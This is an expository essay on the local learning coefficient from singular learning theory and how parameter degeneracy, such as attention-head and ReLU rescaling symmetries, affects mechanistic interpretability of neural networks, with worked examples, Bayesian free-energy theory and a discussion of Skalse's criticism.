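# The Local Learning Coefficient and the Ambiguity of Mechanistic Explanations

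## Why one function can have many sets of weights

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It passes an input, such as a passage of text, through a stack of layers to produce an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The numbers that a layer produces for one particular input are its activations. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them little by little until the outputs fit a body of data. Engineers design this process, but they don't choose what the network learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the result an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

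Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs by examining its internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. Researchers look for the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, then test their explanation by altering those parts. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, did this for a language model that had partly learned to close nested brackets. They assigned roles to 26 of its 144 components and located the directions in which some of those components store the list of open brackets. Removing those directions reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left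 it at about 60%.

Activations are easier to interpret than weights because they vary with the input, so a researcher can look for what they vary with. But activations only show what the network did on the inputs somebody tried, whereas the weights stay the same for every input and determine how the network processes it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to popular methods that approximate a network's layers with simpler functions fitted to the activations. Because these functions have a different form from the network's own, it is hard to trace an explanation back to the weights, edit the weights with predictable effects, or predict what the network will do on a different kind of data.

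Very different weights can compute exactly the same function, so part of what a researcher finds in one set of weights may be an accident of where training stopped. This is called degeneracy, and it means that the network's function does not change along some directions, or across whole sets, in the space of weights. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider it a central problem for reverse engineering.

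### From weights to functions

The parameter-to-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses the term fibre for the set of all weight settings that give the same function. For most neural networks the map is not one-to-one, so some fibres contain more than one setting.

Even a model with only two weights can compute one function with many settings of those weights. Suppose the model predicts (u + v)x from an input x. It computes 4x when u = 1 and v = 3, when u = 2 and v = 2, and when u = −50 and v = 54. The fibre of 4x, meaning the set of all weights that produce it, is the line u + v = 4. No amount of data about the model's behaviour is enough to determine where on that line the weights are.

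Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data. The loss landscape is the loss plotted as a height above the space of weights. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby. Ji and colleagues give the example of the loss K(u, v) = (u + v)², whose landscape is a valley with a level floor along the line u = −v. Such floors can be detected with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the landscape curves in each direction. Here all four of its entries are 2. It has an eigenvalue of 4 in the direction (1, 1), up the valley wall, and an eigenvalue of 0 in the direction (1, −1), along the floor. The second is a free direction, meaning that the weights can move along it without changing the network's outputs on the data.

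A zero eigenvalue does not prove that a direction is free, though. Every free direction gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue, but so do some directions in which the loss rises very slowly at first. For example, the loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, yet any movement away from w = 0 raises it.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows the statistician Sumio Watanabe in calling a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must always give different predicted distributions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite everywhere. The Fisher information measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the parameters move in each direction, so the second condition rules out any direction in which the predictions don't change to leading order. Fitting a straight line with a slope and an intercept meets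 both conditions, given inputs that vary and ordinary Gaussian noise. A model that fails either one is singular. The (u + v)x model fails both, and neural networks are singular too. Half the number of parameters is a sound measure of complexity for a regular model, but it overstates the complexity of a singular one. Singular learning theory, Watanabe's theory of singular models, uses the learning coefficient instead.

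### One attention head, counted in full

Real networks contain versions of the (u + v)x model everywhere. The cleanest case sits in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer reads these vectors and adds its own results back in. The part that moves information from one token to another is the attention head. Elhage and colleagues break its work into three steps:

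1. Multiply each token's vector x by a value matrix $W_V$, which gives a shorter value vector.
2. Mix the value vectors of different tokens, in proportions that the head computes separately.
3. Multiply the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$, which restores the full length.

The mixing acts across tokens, while the two matrices act on each token's vector separately. Mixing before or after applying the matrices therefore gives the same result, so the matrices affect the result only through their product $W_O W_V$.

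If a model's running vectors have 768 entries and its heads use vectors with 64, a common head width, then each head's value matrix is 64 by 768 and its output matrix is 768 by 64. Each matrix holds 49,152 numbers, so the two together hold 98,304.

The product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its 589,824 entries cannot vary independently. Because the inner dimension is 64, the product has rank at most 64, meaning that all its columns are combinations of just 64 of them. We can specify such a matrix with 64 independent columns (64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers) and the 64 coefficients that build each of the other 704 columns from those (704 × 64 = 45,056), for a total of 94,208 numbers. The two matrices hold 98,304 numbers, which is 64² = 4,096 more than we need to specify the function they implement.

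The surplus has a simple origin. Choose any invertible 64 by 64 matrix S, and replace $W_O$ with $W_O S$ and $W_V$ with $S^{-1} W_V$. Then

$$(W_O S)(S^{-1} W_V) = W_O W_V,$$

and the head computes what it computed before. As *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) puts it formally, behaviour identifies the pair of matrices only up to such an S. The matrix S has 4,096 entries, each of which can shift a little while S stays invertible. If both weight matrices have full rank, every one of those shifts moves the weights somewhere new, so the head has 4,096 free directions.

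That is one weight in 24, about 4% of the two matrices. But S can change all 98,304 numbers at once, which makes the weights harder to interpret than the percentage suggests. If a researcher notices that the seventh entry of a head's value vector is large for French text and near zero otherwise, a different S would spread that signal across all 64 entries without changing the text the model produces. The finding may still be useful, but it is about one particular factorisation of the head, and nothing in the network's function singles out the seventh entry.

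The proportions used in the mixing step come from another pair of matrices, the query and key matrices, which also matter only through their product. This usually adds another 4,096 free directions, but fewer in models that rotate queries and keys according to a token's position. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) works through a simple case, in which the query weights are multiplied by ten and the key weights are divided by ten. The attention scores stay the same, but the gradients (the rates at which the loss responds to each weight) become ten times smaller for the queries and ten times larger for the keys. A researcher who ranks heads by the size of their gradients can therefore get two different rankings for the same function.

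A standard remedy is to multiply the matrices and study only the products. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the two products as the canonical description of a head for this reason.

### Rescaling and reordering neurons

The other large component of a transformer layer is a bank of neurons. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron with input weight 3, bias −6 and output weight 2 contributes 2·max(0, 3x − 6). Doubling the input weight and bias and halving the output weight gives 1·max(0, 6x − 12), which is the same function of x. The same is true if the input weight and bias are multiplied by any positive factor and the output weight is divided by it. The weights trace a curved path this time, because the product of input and output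 weight stays constant, but there is still one free direction per neuron at each point. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the running vector has entries, so a width of 768 gives 3,072 free directions. A large input weight alone is therefore no evidence that a neuron matters.

Reordering neurons is a discrete symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and attention heads within a layer can be swapped in the same way. These orderings are separate points in weight space, and the swap itself provides no path between them. Reordering therefore adds no free directions and doesn't change the Hessian at any one minimum. It also causes little trouble for someone interpreting the network, since a neuron that moves from position 12 to position 40 still does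 the same job.

The symmetries of a network's architecture do not always account for all the sets of weights that compute the same function. Zhao and colleagues review proofs that they do for networks with the smooth tanh activation, under certain conditions, where the only possible changes are reordering neurons and flipping signs. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, which vary from one setting of the weights to the next. For example, a neuron computing max(0, ax + b) outputs zero for every x when a = 0 and b = 0, and also when a = 0 and b = −1, but no rescaling or reordering connects the two settings. In experiments that the survey describes, a ReLU network was more likely to be free of hidden symmetries when it was wide and less likely when it was deep. Redundancy can also depend on the data, since a network may never receive the inputs for which two sets of weights would give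 different outputs.

### Which weights, which coordinates, which explanation

The word "ambiguous" can refer to three different problems with a network. The one discussed so far is that several settings of the weights compute the same function, and the researcher has only one of them. For the value and output matrices of an attention head, multiplying the two together removes this ambiguity.

A layer's activations are a point in a space of many dimensions, and even with every weight fixed, a researcher has to choose which directions count as the network's variables. Elhage and colleagues point out that the vectors a transformer passes from layer to layer have no "privileged basis". If those vectors are rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to them is rotated to match, the model behaves as before, so there is no special reason to use the 768 axes. Neurons are a more natural choice,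 because ReLU acts on each one separately and a general rotation would change the function. Even so, single neurons are often poor units of explanation.

The explanation can also be ambiguous. Even if two researchers study the same weights and agree on the coordinates, they may give incompatible accounts of how the network does its task, each fitting all the evidence. This is mechanistic ambiguity in the strict sense. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gave an example when it found multiple circuits (subsets of a network that reproduce its behaviour) for the same network.

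### The claim and what could support it

Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) argue that redundant parameters make weights and activations "an obfuscated view of a network's computational features". A suitably adapted learning coefficient measures how much redundancy there is. They conjecture, with some supporting evidence, that a description of the network without this redundancy should be easier to interpret.

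The attention head shows that their premise is true, but it gives the conclusion little support. Its redundancy follows from the architecture, and a single matrix multiplication removes it, as they acknowledge. The case for a new measure rests on redundancy that nobody can identify from a diagram of the network. Singular learning theory gives reason to expect such redundancy in trained networks that generalise well. The argument also has a gap, because the learning coefficient is a property of the weights and its value is the same for two rival explanations of the same weights. A further argument or an experiment is needed to show that fewer redundant weights means fewer rival explanations.

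Mathematics can establish what the local learning coefficient counts under ideal conditions, and calibration on models where its value is known can show whether estimates of it are accurate. Training studies test whether the coefficient changes when a network's mechanism changes. Enumeration studies examine the ambiguity directly by listing every explanation that fits a small network. The most demanding test is to rewrite a network without its redundancy and see whether people find the result easier to understand, because the coefficient could be well defined, accurately estimated and responsive to training, and still not help anyone read the weights.

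## Mathematical theory: the learning coefficient as an effective parameter count

The learning coefficient describes how much volume low-loss weights occupy near a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in a small ball around a minimum w* whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. The learning coefficient describes how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε does.

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with a loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. In d dimensions, a loss that curves upwards in every direction gives an ellipsoid. The length of each of its d axes is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. This exponent is why half the number of parameters is a sound measure of complexity for a regular model.

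Directions in which the loss stays constant add nothing to the exponent. Suppose a model has three weights and its loss is w₁². The weights with a loss below ε fill a slab that is 2√ε thick and extends across the ball in the other two directions. The slab's volume is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, the same exponent as for a regular model with one parameter.

Watanabe proved that, under fairly general conditions, the volume of low-loss weights follows the law

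$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, and it equals 1 for both the disc and the slab, so the logarithm drops out. The effective parameter count 2λ is two for the disc and one for the slab.

Watanabe's coefficient covers the whole space of weights. Lau and colleagues restricted it to a ball around one minimum to get the local learning coefficient (LLC). The ball has to be small enough to exclude any nearby minimum that is more degenerate. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) explains that the global coefficient is the lowest local coefficient among all the optimal weights. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) also interpret λ as an amount of information.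 Once the error is small, specifying the weights closely enough to halve the error takes λ more bits, which is one bit for the disc and half a bit for the slab.

### Why the Hessian is not enough

In the slab, the Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue, and half of one is the right answer. It would be convenient if λ were always half the Hessian's rank (its number of non-zero eigenvalues), but a very small network shows that it isn't. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is always zero, so its squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂². This loss is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss region is a cross with arms that narrow as they extend outwards, and its area is

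$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{w}\,dw\right) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(-\log\varepsilon).$$

The second term dominates as ε goes to zero, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the point where the axes cross. The low-loss region around any other point on the axes is an ordinary strip, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

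For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the same calculation gives an area of $8\varepsilon^{1/4} - 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. When ε is one millionth, this region covers 0.249 of the square's total area of 4, while the disc has an area of 0.000003.

Both losses have a Hessian of zero at the origin, because every term has degree four or more. Half the Hessian's rank is therefore 0 for both, while λ is 1/2 for one and 1/4 for the other. Half the rank is only a lower bound on λ. If the Hessian has rank r, then in suitable coordinates the loss rises at least quadratically in r directions. The low-loss region is at most about √ε wide in each of them, so its volume is at most a multiple of $\varepsilon^{r/2}$, and λ is at least r/2. The upper bound is d/2, because a smooth loss rises at most quadratically from a minimum, so the region contains a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε.

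| Loss | Half the Hessian's rank at the origin | λ | d/2 | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁², in three dimensions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The Hessian's rank gives a lower bound on complexity, although *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) originally described it as an upper bound and later corrected this. Counting zero eigenvalues can therefore overstate the redundancy in a network but never understate it.

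### Poles, monomials and blow-ups

Working out areas by hand soon becomes impractical. Algebraic geometers get the same exponent from the zeta function

$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z\,dw,$$

where K(w) is the excess loss L(w) − L(w*) and the integral runs over the ball. It converges when z has a positive real part, and it extends to the rest of the complex plane except for isolated points, its poles, where it becomes infinite. The volume law determines where the largest pole is. If we group the weights by their excess loss t, the integral becomes ∫ tᶻ V′(t) dt. When V(t) = c tᵏ with k = λ, integrating from 0 to 1 gives cλ/(z + λ), which has a pole at z = −λ. A logarithm in the volume law raises the order of the pole, so m is its order.

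In this setting λ is called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) defines λ equivalently as the smallest power s for which the integral of 1/Kˢ near the minimum is infinite. Conventions for the threshold differ by a factor of two. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) applies the threshold to the functions whose squares make up the loss, and takes half of it as the learning coefficient. Under that convention, the threshold itself is the effective parameter count.

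The zeta function is easy to calculate when the loss is a single monomial, because the integral splits into one factor per weight. For w₁²w₂⁴ on the same square as before,

$$\zeta(z) = \frac{2}{2z+1}\cdot\frac{2}{4z+1}.$$

The poles are at −1/2 and −1/4, and the larger one gives λ = 1/4. For w₁²w₂², both factors are 2/(2z + 1), so the pole at −1/2 is double, which is why m = 2.

Most losses are not monomials, but Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates can turn them into monomials. This is resolution of singularities. It covers the neighbourhood of the minimum with patches, each with its own coordinates u, in which

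$$K = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$$

and the change of variables multiplies volumes by $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$, times a factor that is never zero. Each coordinate then contributes an integral of $|u_j|^{2k_j z + h_j}$, whose pole is at −(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The largest pole therefore gives

$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

where the minimum runs over every patch and every coordinate with kⱼ above zero. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch that attain this minimum.

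The disc is the simplest case that needs a change of coordinates, because w₁² + w₂² is a sum. The substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv makes v the slope of the line from the origin to the point (w₁, w₂), and it replaces the origin with a whole line of slopes. Geometers call this a blow-up. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²). Since 1 + v² is never zero, only the factor u² affects the result, so k = 1. The determinant of the substitution is u, so h = 1. The rule gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the area of the disc. A second patch with w₁ and w₂ swapped covers the vertical direction and gives the same value.

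### What λ does in Bayesian statistics

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior distribution φ(w) and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data. If the loss Lₙ is the average negative log-likelihood over n samples, the likelihood is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, and the total is

$$Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

This is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the data. Statisticians use it to compare models and call its negative logarithm the free energy, Fₙ.

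The volume law tells us how the free energy grows. Suppose for now that the average loss on the samples equals the true expected loss L, and that the prior is flat. Grouping the weights by excess loss again, with m = 1, gives

$$Z_n \approx e^{-nL(w^*)}\int_0^\infty e^{-nt}\,c\lambda\,t^{\lambda-1}\,dt = e^{-nL(w^*)}\,c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

The exponential suppresses weights whose excess loss is much more than 1/n, and the volume of the rest is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking logarithms, and restoring the multiplicity, gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

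$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

The last term is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. A prior that is positive at the minimum affects only this remainder. This derivation ignores the random gap between Lₙ and L, which causes most of the difficulty in Watanabe's proof.

For a regular model λ is d/2, and the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, which Schwarz introduced in 1978 for choosing between models. It adds a penalty of (d/2) log n to a model's misfit. In a singular model this penalty also counts weights that do nothing, so λ replaces d/2. λ also replaces the parameter count in the formula for Bayesian generalisation error, as Furman and Lau note. The expected loss on the next sample equals the rise in expected free energy from n to n + 1 samples, which is about L(w*) + λ/n.

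The formula also determines which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. If two regions of weight space reach the same loss and one has a λ that is lower by 1, the odds in its favour grow in proportion to n. The learner can also prefer a region with a higher loss if its λ is low enough. Suppose a region's loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 5. With 10,000 samples, the extra loss adds 10 to the free energy and the lower λ subtracts 46, so the learner prefers the more degenerate region. With 100,000 samples, the extra loss adds 100 and the lower λ subtracts 58, so the learner prefers the more accurate region. Among solutions that fit equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data settles on those with the most redundancy. Singular learning theory therefore predicts that trained networks contain redundancy that their architecture does not require.

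### Changing coordinates and dropping weights

A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse does not change λ. In a small neighbourhood, it multiplies every volume by a factor between two positive constants. The new V(ε) therefore lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, so the two volumes have the same exponent and multiplicity. The volume itself changes, as Lau and colleagues stress, so the result holds only in the limit of small ε.

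Curvature is not invariant in this way. Suppose the two-weight network learns to multiply its input by 4, so that the loss is (w₁w₂ − 4)². The settings (2, 2) and (40, 0.1) compute the same function, and λ is 1/2 at both. But the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalue is 16 at the first and about 3,200 at the second, so a measure of flatness would rank the first as far simpler.

This invariance limits what rewriting a network can achieve. Rotating the weights, rescaling them, or replacing an attention head's matrices with an equivalent pair changes neither λ nor the nominal number of weights, so the redundancy, which is the difference between that number and 2λ, also stays the same. A good choice of coordinates can only make the redundancy visible. For the loss (u + v)², the coordinates s = u + v and t = u − v turn the loss into s². The loss does not depend on t, so dropping t reduces the nominal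 count from two to one, which is 2λ.

We can't always remove redundancy this neatly. The effective parameter count for the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is 1/2, which can't be a number of weights. If a network computes w₁w₂²x, we can replace its two weights with the single weight p = w₁w₂². The loss becomes p², and λ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The invariance doesn't apply here because the step from two weights to one isn't invertible. At a crossing or a similar singular point, 2λ still describes how fast the low-loss region shrinks, but it isn't the number of weights left after removing the redundancy.

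### Where exact values exist

Resolving the singularities of a realistic network is far beyond current methods, so exact learning coefficients are known for only a few families of models. The most useful for deep learning are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. They can only compute what one matrix could compute, but many settings of their weights give the same product. Miki Aoyagi derived their learning coefficient in 2024, and *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates it in a form that is easy to evaluate.

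Take ℓ weight matrices, whose true product has rank r. Subtract r from the width of every layer, including the input and output, to get the ℓ + 1 excess widths Mⱼ, and let S be their sum. If no excess width is greater than S/ℓ, then

$$\lambda = \frac{r(H_{\text{in}} + H_{\text{out}} - r)}{2} + \frac{S^2}{4\ell} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_j M_j^2 + \frac{a(\ell-a)}{4\ell},$$

where $H_{\text{in}}$ and $H_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output widths and a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. The multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. If some layers are wider than the condition allows, the last three terms use only the narrower ones.

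For example, suppose the product of two 2 by 2 matrices is zero. Then r = 0, ℓ = 2, S = 6 and a = 0, so λ = 36/8 − 12/4 = 3/2. The network has eight weights but an effective parameter count of three, which is the fewest conditions on the weights that make the product zero. Setting either matrix to zero takes four conditions. Three are enough if both matrices have rank 1 (one condition each) and the second discards the only direction the first can produce (one more). Adding a third 2 by 2 matrix would raise the number of weights to 12 but leave λ at 3/2. In Lau and colleagues' randomly generated deep linear networks, λ even tends to fall with depth, although the number of weights rises. Aoyagi shows that adding biases to every layer raises λ by only half the output width, so the biases in the hidden layers are redundant.

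The value and output matrices of an attention head form a linear network with widths 768, 64 and 768 and a total of 98,304 weights. If their product has the full rank of 64 and the inputs vary in all directions, the formula gives λ = 47,104. The effective parameter count is 2λ = 94,208, which matches the earlier count and leaves a redundancy of 4,096. If the head's task only needs a product of rank 32, the formula gives λ = 35,712 and an effective parameter count of 71,424, so the redundancy rises to 26,880.

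A matrix of rank 32 takes only 48,128 numbers to specify, but the effective parameter count is 71,424. The difference comes from keeping the spare half of the head from contributing to the product. The effective parameter count therefore depends on the architecture that implements a function, and it can exceed the length of the function's shortest description. Multiplying the two matrices together and treating all 589,824 entries of the product as free weights would remove the redundancy, but λ would rise to 294,912 because the new model could also represent matrices of higher rank.

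Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that finds λ for any model with two parameters whose loss is a polynomial with rational coefficients. It uses the Newton polygon, which we draw by marking a point (α, β) for each term $x^\alpha y^\beta$, shading everything above and to the right of each point, and filling in the shape until it is convex. If the diagonal enters the shaded region at (δ, δ), then λ is usually 1/δ. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has one point at (2, 4), so the diagonal enters at (4, 4) and λ is 1/4, as before.

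The exceptions arise when terms cancel. The terms of (u + v)² give points at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The diagonal enters the polygon at (1, 1), which suggests λ = 1, but the true value is 1/2. The algorithm detects such cases from a repeated root in a polynomial attached to the polygon's edge, and changes coordinates to remove it. Here it replaces v with v − u, which leaves only v² and gives the correct answer. Earlier versions of this method could change coordinates forever. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a limit on the number of changes that depends only on the degrees of the polynomial, and show how to read off λ once that limit is reached.

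They applied the algorithm to networks that square their activations and use the same 2 by 2 matrix, whose entries depend on two parameters, in every layer. At the origin, λ falls from 3/4 with one layer to 1/4 with two and 3/124 with five. Calculating the last value took under four minutes. With cubes instead of squares, the five-layer calculation did not finish within an hour. The method also requires a loss that is equivalent to a polynomial, which most neural networks do not have.

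Mathematicians have also worked out exact coefficients for some other models, including mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and networks with one hidden layer. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that there is still no general procedure, even for sets of matrices defined by a rank condition. For a language model, λ has to be estimated by sampling.

### Skalse's criticism and the limits of the theorems

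These theorems are about Bayesian learners with unlimited data. Engineers train networks on finite data by gradient descent, which follows a single path through weight space and stops at a single point. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the role of λ in determining which solutions a learner favors has been proven only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it carries over to gradient descent.

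In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, who had worked on why neural networks generalise, considers gradient descent similar enough to Bayesian sampling in practice. He objects instead to the inference from a low λ to a simple function. Neural networks can express many functions that fit their training data but fail on new data, yet training usually finds a function that works on both. Some accounts of singular learning theory explained this by saying that learners prefer a low λ, that a low λ means a simple function, and that simple functions generalise. Skalse replies that the second claim depends on how a particular model maps weights to functions, and that the theory provides almost no information about this map.

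Skalse's example is a machine with 15 weights that produces polynomials of degree four. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse argues that, among the polynomials that fit a single data point, this machine is biased towards the more complex ones because more directions in weight space leave them unchanged, but the example doesn't work as he describes. With one data point, the error always changes when the constant term does, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. With enough data to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 whichever polynomial is correct. Only the multiplicity differs, from 11 for the constant function 1 down to 7 for x⁴, and a higher multiplicity slightly favours the simpler function.

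His general point still holds, because Lau and colleagues constructed an example that works. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the squared error grows like w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16 for the lookup table. Near w = 1 it grows quadratically, so λ is 1/2 for the simple function. A Bayesian learner using this model therefore needs less information to learn the lookup table than the simple function. They conclude that λ measures how complex a function is for a particular model to implement, not how complex the function is in itself.

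Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of that paper, largely agreed with Skalse in the discussion below the post. He separated the question of how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do. He thought the theory was close to answering the first, given the assumptions about data and training, but far from answering the second. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. He also accepted that a low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks, and objected only to the claim that the theorems prove this.

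Another commenter gave a reason the two should go together. If a network with three neurons generates the data and a network with four learns it, the spare neuron provides extra free directions, so λ is lower than for data that needs all four. The attention head shows the same effect, with a lower λ at rank 32 than at rank 64. Skalse objected that this assumes the world resembles the output of small networks. That assumption matters for explaining generalisation, but much less for measuring how many of a network's weights are redundant, since a measure of redundancy should depend on the architecture. Interpretability researchers can't take a low λ as evidence that a network's mechanism is simple by human standards.

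The assumption of unlimited data is a more serious problem for them. Skalse notes that classical theory already explains generalisation in that limit. He adds that ReLU networks break singular learning theory's requirement that the loss be analytic (equal to its power series near each point), and that this could matter when combined with the limit. Murfet replies that only experiments can settle whether the limit is a good guide, and that the free energy formula worked well with fairly little data in a small test model. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives a less optimistic assessment, in which the theory is exact once there is enough data, but its errors with finite data could grow exponentially with the number of weights.

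The limit ε → 0 can mislead even in a model with one weight. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². The Hessian at the minimum is not zero, so λ is 1/2 and the model counts as regular. But the quadratic term only dominates when the excess loss is below about $10^{-8}$. Above that, the volume of the region with excess loss below ε shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, as if λ were 1/4, and a Bayesian learner would need more than about 100 million samples to detect the difference. Trained networks have many directions that are almost but not exactly free. None of them count as redundant in the limit, so a useful measure of redundancy has to fix a loss scale instead of letting ε go to zero.

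## Adapting the coefficient to count the equivalent weights of one network

Bushnaq and colleagues want to count the ways a network's weights could change while the network still computes the same function, or nearly the same one. They name three obstacles to using the LLC for this, including the limit ε → 0.

Networks with the same loss can compute different functions. Suppose a model has a single weight t, outputs cos t on one input and sin t on another, and should output zero on both. Its mean squared error is (cos² t + sin² t)/2, which is 1/2 for every t. Because the loss is constant, the volume of low-loss weights doesn't shrink as the loss threshold tightens, and λ is zero. But each t in [0, 2π) gives a different function. Equal loss can hide such differences only when a network falls short of the best possible loss.

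Real networks are also rarely at a minimum, because engineers usually stop training before the weights settle. If the loss still slopes downwards at w*, part of any ball around w* has a lower loss than w*. That part counts as low-loss however small ε is, so the exponent is again zero. The problem is milder in practice. According to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Lau and colleagues' estimator recovers the coefficient of a nearby minimum when applied to trained weights.

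The remaining obstacle is that the limit ε → 0 counts only exact equivalences. Bushnaq and colleagues think of a trained network as a core algorithm plus noise that isn't worth interpreting. For example, removing some parts of a transformer trained on modular addition lowers its loss. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to count two networks as the same function if they behave identically once the noise is removed, even if their outputs differ beforehand.

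### Behavioural loss

Their remedy for the first two obstacles is to compare the altered network with the original network instead of with the correct answers. For a dataset of n inputs, the behavioural loss is

$$L_B(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert f_w(x) - f_{w^*}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $f_{w^*}$ is the original network and $f_w$ is the same network with altered weights. Nobody trains on this loss. It only defines a new landscape, in which w* is always a minimum because the loss there is zero. Any other weights with zero behavioural loss must give the same outputs as the original on every input in the dataset.

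In the model with outputs cos t and sin t, the behavioural loss is 1 − cos(t − t*), or about (t − t*)²/2 near t*. Its learning coefficient is 1/2, so the effective parameter count is one, which is correct because the model has one weight and that weight affects the outputs.

The squared difference is an arbitrary choice, and any loss works if it is never negative and is zero only when the outputs agree. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The choice of dataset matters more, because two networks that agree on the dataset and differ everywhere else have a behavioural loss of zero.

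### A finite loss scale

For the remaining obstacle, Bushnaq and colleagues simply don't take the limit. They define the learning coefficient at a loss scale ε as

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon),$$

which is the slope of log V plotted against log ε. If the volume follows an exact power law, the slope is the same at every scale. Otherwise it changes with ε. The effective parameter count is 2λ_B(ε), where the subscript means that the volume comes from the behavioural loss.

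Their example, L(w) = c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, has the same form as the earlier one-weight loss w⁴ + 0.0001w². The region with loss below ε is an interval from −w to w, where L(w) = ε. Its volume is 2w, and differentiating gives

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \frac{L(w)}{w\,L'(w)} = \frac{c^2 + w^2}{2c^2 + 4w^2}.$$

This is close to 1/2, as for a quadratic loss, when w is much smaller than c, and close to 1/4, as for a quartic loss, when w is much larger. The change happens at a loss of order c⁴, because the two terms of the loss are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.

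For c = 0.1, that is around 0.0001:

| ε | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

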